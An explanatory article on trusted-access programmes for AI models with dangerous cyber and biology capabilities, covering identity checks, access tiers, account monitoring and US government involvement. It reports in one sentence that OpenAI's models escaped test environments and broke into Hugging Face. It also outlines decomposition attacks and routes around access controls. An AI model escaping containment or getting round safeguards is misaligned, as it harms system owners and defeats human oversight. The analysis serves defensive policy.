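# Access controls for AI models with dangerous capabilities: verification, account monitoring and the limits of trusting approved users

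## What access controls are and whom they are meant to stop

Access controls for AI models are the rules and technical checks a developer uses to decide who may use a model and what they may do with it. Anyone can sign up for a generally available model, which comes with standard safeguards. For a few models with dangerous skills, mostly in cybersecurity and biology, developers run a trusted access programme instead. People and organisations apply, the developer checks them, and those who pass become approved users of a more capable model, or of the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its cybersecurity programme Daybreak. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs the Cyber Verification Program.

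### Why the user's identity matters

Much of the work in these fields is dual-use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful purposes. A software vulnerability is a flaw that can let an intruder in, and finding one takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person asking may want to patch the code or to break into a system that runs it. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives an example from biology, the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need to know this, and someone trying to make a virus that escapes the immune system would want to know it too.

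A developer who treats all users alike fails some legitimate users or helps some attackers. Anthropic leans towards refusal. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and the company is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they block by mistake. If a model refuses only plainly harmful requests, an attacker can split a forbidden question into a series of ordinary-looking ones and collect the answers, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. A model can weigh the reasons a user gives, but anyone can claim to work for a hospital. Wybitul proposes using evidence from outside the conversation that is harder to fake, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

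The case for verifying users' identities is stronger for requests the model would otherwise refuse. If the developer asks for verification only for these requests, honest users lose nothing, since they can accept the refusal as before or prove who they are and get an answer. This is a strict improvement, as Wybitul calls it, only if the check turns away nearly everyone with bad intentions, which Wybitul assumes but does not test.

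Requiring verification for questions that anyone can now ask would hinder decomposition attacks but inconvenience honest users. As an upper limit for pathogen biology, Wybitul estimates that verifying every query on the subject would affect about 0.85% of all queries. Constitutional Classifiers, an existing filter system, wrongly refuse around 0.5%, so the added friction looks bearable. Wybitul's paper is a conceptual proposal and does not measure how many attackers the check would stop.

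### From structured access to trusted access

The idea predates the programmes. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that AI developers had focused too much on which models and code to publish, and that the central question was how people should get to use the technology. Under structured access, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet, so they can use the model without getting a copy.

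Shevlane's first reason was that a developer cannot take back a published file, and whoever receives it can pass it on. Publishing only part of a system also works badly. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole system. A developer that hosts its model can offer different terms to different users, monitor how they use the model, and cut off those who break the rules. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through a web page and an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model.

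Access controls on a hosted model help only while its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay secure. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no account and no supervision. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that further training easily removes the safeguards from a stolen or published model. They treat protecting the weights as a separate task with its own measures, such as limiting how many employees can access them on their own authority. Trusted access programmes cover only the hosted model, so even a perfect one would do nothing about stolen weights or about capable open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. When OpenAI launched its programme, it expected that many models with strong cyber skills would soon exist, including open-weight ones.

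Shevlane said less about how a developer should tell a safe user from a dangerous one. Shah and colleagues suggested borrowing know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking, where the law requires institutions to check who a customer is and why they want a service. An AI developer could ask for government-issued identification, consult lists of known terrorists, review the applicant's past queries and require a statement of intended use, then monitor whether the account's requests matched that statement. They called the field nascent and expected that many options remained unexplored. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more cautious. It classes training a model to refuse harmful requests as a "tame" technical problem, but validating KYC information as a "wicked" one, meaning that it is open-ended and has no purely technical solution.

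Companies put the idea into practice for cybersecurity in 2026:

- On 5 February OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.
- On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, to a group of large technology companies and other launch partners and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), including some in every major operating system and web browser.
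- On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was widening its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) records.
- On 10 August OpenAI divided its programme, by then part of Daybreak, into two access tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic followed on 6 October with three tiers of its own and moved the Glasswing members into the highest.
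- On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of customers in the Red tier. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that it came with extra identity, account-security and monitoring requirements.

Anthropic and OpenAI began with different approaches to access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted Anthropic's short list of hand-picked organisations with OpenAI's plan to admit anyone who could pass verification, and described OpenAI as shifting its effort from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, and that clear criteria such as KYC checks are fairer than deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.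 By October both companies had tiered access, and individuals could apply for the lowest tier. As a programme admits more users this way, its operator knows less about each one first-hand and depends more on the checks.

### One request, layer by layer

A working programme layers several controls, which are easiest to tell apart by following one request through them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a request about a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used piece of website software. The user asks the model for a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to check that a repair holds. Suppose the user is a security engineer with an approved account.

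Access controls start well before a user sends the model a request. Identity verification establishes that an applicant is the person or organisation they claim to be. The wider know-your-customer (KYC) review covers what they want to use the model for. If the applicant passes both, the developer assigns the account to an access tier, a level within the programme with its own permitted uses, checks and security requirements.

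To use the account, the engineer presents a credential, which shows that a request comes from an approved account. It may be a password, a hardware security key or an API key (a secret string that lets a program use the model). The system checks the credential, not who is using it, so anyone with a copy of an API key can use it until it expires or the developer revokes it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ask for phishing-resistant authentication, a sign-in method that a fake login page cannot capture and reuse, in some or all of their tiers.

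In OpenAI's current system, the standard safeguards on recent models still apply to approved users unless someone switches Daybreak on for the request. This requirement protects against accidents more than against attackers, because a thief with the right credential can also switch Daybreak on.

The request then goes to a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags dangerous ones. In OpenAI's example, a request from an ordinary account stops here with a notice about possible cybersecurity risk. The classifiers let more through from an approved account, and the request reaches the main model, which is itself trained to refuse some requests. In OpenAI's demonstration, the default GPT-5.5, where it answered at all, declined to write the exploit and offered a tool for detecting vulnerable versions. Under trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit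 and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

Developers can loosen classifiers and trained refusals separately, but loosening only one may have little effect. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the system-level screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. A developer can therefore spare many users over-cautious filters while reserving the most dangerous help for a much smaller group, provided the model's own refusals remain effective.

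Account-level monitoring takes place after the model has answered. The developer judges an account by its pattern of use over time as well as by single requests, and can narrow or revoke the account's access if the pattern looks wrong. This requires records, so the developer loses sight of much of the pattern under zero data retention, where it does not store a customer's requests and answers. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on such arrangements.

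In a further step of OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked for a test of the exploit on a live website, giving only a domain name. GPT-5.5 under ordinary trusted access refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, built the attack and tried it on a local test machine. The prompt contained no evidence that the user owned the site or had permission to attack it, so much depended on whether the account holder could be trusted. OpenAI wrote that it needs to be surer of the user's identity, the systems under test and the permission to test them before it can widen access responsibly. An identity check covers only the first of these, and only for the day of the check.

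### Four routes to misuse

A person who means harm can reach a restricted model through an approved account in four ways.

The people access controls are meant to stop can apply under a false identity, using forged or borrowed documents or a company that exists only on paper. Identity verification is meant to detect this.

They can also apply under their own name. An applicant with a genuine passport, a real job in security and no criminal record will pass an identity check even when it works correctly. Wybitul concedes that simple ID checks, which cost less than two dollars a user, serve mainly to deter and to leave a trail for investigators. Deterrence works on people who fear the police, but probably much less on someone whose own government protects them. A review of the applicant's purpose and circumstances can do more. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification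 Program*, lists several grounds for turning organisations away, including the risk that capabilities could be diverted, the risk that someone could compel access, and doubts about whom the work is ultimately for.

An outsider can skip the application and use an account that somebody else obtained honestly. The outsider may steal the credential, borrow it from a careless colleague or buy it. Good sign-in security helps an account holder keep a thief out, but a holder who sells access can hand over a hardware key along with the password. OpenAI forbids approved users to share or resell access, but it has to detect violations to enforce that rule.

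The last route is through insiders, including contractors, who have legitimate access and misuse it or pass it on. The developer may never have checked these people itself. OpenAI may verify an enterprise customer without checking individual users' identities. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a single approval in the middle tier covers up to 75 people, and the organisation attests that it has done background checks.

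The table shows how each layer applies to each of these routes. The entries are judgements based on how each control works, because nobody has measured the controls side by side.

| Layer | Malicious applicant, false identity | Malicious applicant, true identity | Outsider with a stolen, shared or bought account | Approved insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Main defence | Deters some; leaves a trail | Little, unless the developer repeats the check | Little; may cover only the employer |
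| Review of purpose and background | Helps: an invented firm has little history | Helps if the person has a record or a weak story | None | Little, unless the employer vets its staff |
| Credential security | None | None | Strong against theft, weak against a willing seller | None |
| Remaining refusals and classifiers | Stop what the tier still forbids | Stop what the tier still forbids | Stop what the tier still forbids | Stop what the tier still forbids |
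| Account-level monitoring | Can catch misuse once it begins | Can catch misuse once it begins | Good chance if behaviour changes suddenly | Hardest case: misuse can resemble the job |
| Revocation | Ends access after detection | Ends access after detection | Ends access after detection | Ends access after detection |

Identity verification is the main defence in only one column. Only the controls that operate after approval cover all four routes. A trusted access programme deliberately weakens one of these controls, the model's refusals, because approved users applied to get fewer of them. Monitoring has to make up the difference, but it works late, since revoking an account cannot recall an exploit that the model has already written.

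Harm can occur without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped their test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Johnson reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident. A well-meaning approved user can cause something similar by giving a permissive model too much freedom. Vetting the user does not prevent this, but restricting which systems the model may access can.

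## Deciding what to restrict and who may apply

A developer setting up a trusted access programme has to decide which work needs approval and which work nobody may do. It then has to decide how many access tiers to have, who may apply for each, how many people one approval covers and who decides on applications. Anthropic and OpenAI have published most of their answers, which differ on several points.

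### Which work needs approval

The usual test for restricting a task is whether it has a legitimate defensive use. Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, describes how Anthropic applied this test in an earlier version of the programme. Writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk have almost no defensive use, so Anthropic blocked them for everyone. It blocked exploiting vulnerabilities by default but let approved users do it, because a defender may need to know whether a flaw is real.

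The current programme keeps a similar division. Anyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and triage security alerts. Approved users can do more, depending on their tier, but Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
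- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Most of these items describe outcomes, and a request for an exploit seldom reveals what the outcome will be. The last item applies only to people who state their intentions. The list is probably more useful for deciding whether to remove a user than for filtering single requests.

OpenAI puts more weight on permission. Under its Cyber Abuse Policy, dual-use work becomes abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. Whether an exploit is acceptable can therefore depend on which network it is used on.

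Approval in one field need not carry over to another. Anthropic's programme loosens only cybersecurity safeguards, so biology safeguards still apply to users in the highest tier. This limits what someone can do with a stolen account.

A developer can also restrict the model while releasing its results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less room to do so. Anthropic therefore runs its restricted Mythos 5 model inside Claude Security, a scanning tool for enterprise customers. The customer picks a code repository and gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. The list is still sensitive, because an attacker could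 use a description of an unfixed flaw in widely used code.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began by choosing which organisations could take part. Its programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. The first participants included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the programme had about 50 participants before it expanded in June to include power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The same article cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

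The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing and accepted applications. Until October 2026 it had one level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The revised programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building tools to detect attacks, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing (simulated break-ins), exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
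| Intended users | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Testing firms and in-house red teams, whose job is to play the attacker | Teams testing systems such as power grids, flight operations and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| People covered | No default limit for an organisation | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
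| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes the same families of models, so the tiers differ mainly in what their safeguards allow. In April, only Glasswing members could use a Mythos model. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply for access to one and may get an answer in two days, but would face far more safeguards than a Specialized user does.

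Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators. An applicant for this top tier must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. While reviewing an application for a higher tier, Anthropic grants the applicant any lower tier it qualifies for, so a slow review does not leave a defender without access. Former Glasswing members do not need new approval for current models.

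The caps limit how many potential insiders one approval creates. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would misuse the access, independently of the others. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2.5% for 25 people, 7.2% for 75 and 63% for 1,000. But a cap on each organisation does not limit the total number of people with access across the programme. At the same assumed rate, 100 red teams of 75 people would include, on average, seven or eight who would misuse it.

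On its platform for API customers, Anthropic counts every administrator of the organisation towards the cap. If an organisation exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the cap. Organisations can add people without reapplying, but for the two higher tiers those people must belong to the team named in the application. Defense Access is much looser, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

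Anthropic says that a company whose main business is not defensive may be ineligible, and that it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI seems more willing to admit such organisations, as its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists defence and law enforcement organisations among the 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces using its programme.

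### Serving customers

Approval for any of Anthropic's tiers covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to use its access to serve customers needs a separate approval for each service or product. Without this rule, one approved firm could give the model to thousands of people whom Anthropic had never checked.

Anthropic's approval depends on how much direct access customers have to the model. It accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's own staff use Claude and customers see only finished work that staff have reviewed, such as a report. It also accepts applications for what it calls constrained products, but only with Defense Access. In these, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model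 themselves. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak users from serving customers and has a separate programme for partners that do, including consultancies such as Accenture and security companies such as CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps access to the underlying model to itself, agrees the boundaries of each job with the customer and reviews the findings.

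### OpenAI's permissions, model by model

OpenAI's two tiers differ in which models they include and how often those models refuse. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work and is open to organisations and individual adults. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Only organisations can apply for it, although a few individuals have access as exceptions. The permissions below come from OpenAI's current help page. "Reduced refusals" means the model helps with more security work once the user switches Daybreak on.

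| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
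| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user has to choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. OpenAI is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, so the tier seems to get them for the newest models after a delay. The delay gives OpenAI time to see how a small group uses a model before thousands of people get the version that refuses less. It also means that what a user approved for a tier may do changes with each release.

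GPT-6 Cyber is almost a third tier, because organisations with Red access need further approval to use it. Anthropic defines its top tier by the systems being tested, while OpenAI requires the extra approval for a particular model. Anthropic's rule is more closely tied to the harm it is meant to prevent, but OpenAI's is easier to enforce because a developer always knows which model a customer is using and often does not know what the customer is attacking.

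### One task at each level

Suppose an electricity company wants to know whether an intruder could break into its office network and from there reach the systems that control the grid. Its security team owns both networks and has permission to test them.

| Approval | With Anthropic | With OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Review the company's code, patch known flaws and triage alerts. The model may block an attempt to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. | Model likely threats, review code and write patches, with standard refusals for riskier requests. |
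| Defense Access or Daybreak Blue | Check which reported flaws are real, analyse malware and investigate a suspected intrusion. | Do similar work and check that patches hold. |
| Red Team Access or Daybreak Red | Carry out a simulated break-in on the office network and write exploits for it. | Carry out an authorised break-in with a specialised cyber model. |
| Specialized Access or GPT-6 Cyber approval | Extend the attack to the grid's control systems. | Do the same kinds of work as in Red with a newer specialised model. |

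The biggest step is between the second and third rows, where the team goes from examining weaknesses to exploiting them. OpenAI lists penetration testing of live systems among the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses with Blue access. The electricity company can do most of its daily defensive work without taking that step.

Even with Specialized Access, the testers may not cut off the power, because Anthropic's ban on physical damage still applies. If the company hires an outside firm to do the testing, that firm must submit its own application to Anthropic and get separate approval to serve clients.

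The boundary between the last two rows is hard to enforce during a test because office and control networks are often connected, and a model given only a list of addresses may not detect when it has moved from one to the other. The company also needs to set that limit in its own systems.

### How the biology rules differ

OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology models for tasks such as analysing genetic data, choosing drug targets and planning experiments. In April 2026, it limited the first release to qualified enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). On 11 September, it opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper governance and safety oversight, and restrict access to approved users in secure systems.

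These eligibility rules matter more for safety than those for Daybreak Blue, because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats trusted access as the primary safeguard. If the wrong organisation gains access, the model's refusals will do less to prevent misuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes newer models, one of which, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available to a limited set of approved organisations. Moving from Discovery to Research requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, so it appears to accept less monitoring where it has vetted an organisation more thoroughly.

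A third route, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers the company's general-purpose models and is also open only to organisations. The research must fit the applicant's institutional mission and stay within the uses described in the application, and the organisation must name someone responsible for insider threats.

An independent security researcher can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but none of these biology programmes has a tier for individuals. The head of a laboratory at a US university can apply through an academic plan, but approval covers only that laboratory. Laboratories elsewhere must apply through an organisation with an Enterprise or Business agreement.

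One likely reason for the difference is that a penetration tester can show that a system's owner agreed to the test, while no one can consent for everyone a dangerous pathogen might infect. Under the biology rules, access depends instead on whether a responsible institution supervises the work. This excludes competent people who work outside institutions, and it relies on the institution to notice if one of its own scientists misuses that access.

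Rosalind Biodefense puts more weight on the project. Under this programme, OpenAI pays for access to GPT-Rosalind for teams building defences against biological threats, such as disease surveillance or vaccines. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the programme is open to qualified applicants anywhere. One of the first participants was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. At the same time, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions.

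Applicants to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* explain what they will build, why AI would help and how they will work responsibly. Universities, nonprofits and small companies can apply, and those with a clear plan to share their results get priority. The developer can compare an applicant's later use of the model with a specific proposal, but not with a general statement that the applicant does biology.

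### The US government's part

Until June 2026 the companies chose their own users. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models. Participating companies can give evaluators up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners" (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Record reported that companies were to work with the government to select these partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing system.

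Ten days later the Commerce Department was much stricter with Anthropic, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the broadly released version with dual-use cybersecurity work blocked. The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

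Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and it said that other public models could find them too. It complied with the directive, but switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A developer that has never recorded its users' nationality cannot, at short notice, apply a rule that depends on it.

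Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to restrict the model to a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed the model for about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI went along with the request but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

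On the same day, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 organisations regained access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended in early July after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

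After these restrictions ended, it remained unclear who would choose the early users of later models. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials chose who got a model early but left its general release to the developer.

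The White House completed its review framework by early August and showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell who counted as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify. A place on the whitelist was valuable by then, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described it as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

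Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, which is one reason it sets no target date for a decision. It is unclear from the word "collaboration" whether an official can veto an applicant whom Anthropic would accept.

### Who should decide

The developer is the obvious candidate to decide what to restrict and who may apply. It knows the model best, sees how people use it and can change a tier quickly when a new model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. But it also has commercial interests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also need access to models. The AI companies therefore help decide which security companies can compete. CNBC noted that the early users Anthropic and OpenAI chose had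 often included major enterprise customers.

OpenAI says neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, but outsiders cannot check how much a large contract helps. Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity verification or explain the checks behind it, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Published criteria would make favouritism harder. Applicants could prepare, and a firm that was rejected while a similar rival was approved would have grounds to complain. Anthropic already lists the evidence each type of applicant needs and lets them reapply after seven days. But it warns that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval, so the final judgement remains private.

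An attacker can also use published criteria to set up a convincing front company. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some fraud checks secret, but a weaker one for hiding the main requirements, because an attacker who can reapply every week can learn many of them by trial and error, while an honest applicant with a real business to run may give up.

Intelligence agencies may know things that companies don't, such as that an apparently ordinary firm works for a hostile state. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration reportedly believed that a staggered release would let those agencies identify threats before attackers got the technology. Such intelligence is the best reason to involve officials in decisions about the highest tier, where there are few applicants and one mistake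 could affect a power grid.

However, the legal basis for compelling a developer is uncertain. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat online access to a model as an export, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export law as unprecedented. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked this power in June. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

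Critics object even more to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that outside researchers cannot verify the process if the criteria, evaluators and trusted partners are all undisclosed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a transparent and fair process set out in law. An agency could keep its intelligence on a particular applicant secret and still publish the general rules and the grounds for appeal.

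Each method can leave out foreign defenders. The June order cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's two models, and when Mythos 5 first returned, it went only to US organisations. Company rules also exclude people. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment. Caution is reasonable where a government could force a firm to hand over its access. But a hospital in Canada may run the same software as one in Ohio, and excluding it leaves its systems easier to attack without making the flaws harder for an attacker to find.

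Many small defenders lack the staff, money or paperwork to pass a demanding review. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support, with priority for groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations securing open-source software. These funds reduce the cost but do not change who is eligible. A volunteer who maintains widely used software can apply alone for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but authorised break-ins using a less restricted model must go through an organisation that has passed the stricter review.

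## Verifying people and organisations

Once a developer has settled who may apply, it has to assess four things about each applicant: identity (whether they are a real person or organisation), affiliation (whether they work for the organisation they name), competence (whether they can do the work they describe) and intent (whether they mean harm). Applicants can support the first three with documents, but no document shows that someone means no harm, so the developer has to infer intent from everything else it knows about the applicant.

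### What each check establishes

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to verify identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need a physical government-issued document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Scans, photocopies, mobile IDs and employee badges aren't accepted. The document links a name to a face and the selfie links that face to the person holding the phone, but neither shows what that person does for a living.

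An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A match in the official register shows that the company exists, but is much weaker evidence of who runs it, because many registers don't verify the information companies submit. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) cites an owner listed in the British register as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Anthropic's published list includes an identity document for the person applying, but not information about who owns the company.

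An email address on the company's domain shows that the applicant controls a mailbox there. For a well-known bank, this is good evidence of affiliation, though an intern may have a mailbox too. It shows little if the firm is unknown, since anyone can buy a domain. Applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider also run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it, but this does not show that the company's management agreed to the application.

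Professional certificates show that someone passed an exam in a subject such as penetration testing. The reviewer can look up the holder in the issuer's directory and must check that the name there matches the applicant's.

A public record of work, such as conference talks or credit for discovering a vulnerability, is also good evidence of competence. It is some evidence of intent too, because a researcher who has spent years reporting flaws to the affected companies has behaved well so far and has a reputation to lose. Client references show that somebody trusted the applicant with real work, provided the reviewer contacts the client.

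A statement of purpose is the easiest evidence to invent. It becomes more useful after approval, when the developer can compare it with the account's activity.

The ratings below are judgements about how much each check can show when it works properly.

| Check | Identity | Affiliation | Competence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo document and live selfie | Strong | None | None | Weak: leaves a name to trace |
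| Company registration | Strong for the company's existence, weak for its owners | Weak | None | None |
| Email on the company's domain | Weak | Fairly strong if the company is well known | None | None |
| Professional certificate | Some, if the name matches | None | Strong | None |
| Public record of work | Some | Some | Strong | Weak: past conduct and a reputation to lose |
| Client reference | Some | Fairly strong if the client confirms it | Fairly strong | Weak: past conduct |
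| Statement of purpose | None | None | Weak | Weak |

None of the checks provides strong evidence of an applicant's intent. Competence can even make approval riskier, because a skilled attacker can pass the same exam as a skilled defender and, once approved, do more damage than an amateur.

### Anthropic's evidence lists

Anthropic asks for more evidence as access widens. Individuals applying for Defense Access must verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. The published requirements for individuals do not include a certificate or other proof of competence. Organisations applying for the same tier go through business verification instead.

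The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. Several options involve CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least 12 months. Also the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one of certified team members, public work or a redacted internal test report |
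| Established testing firm | Any one of a listing as an organisation that assigns CVE numbers, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm | Registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted work contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
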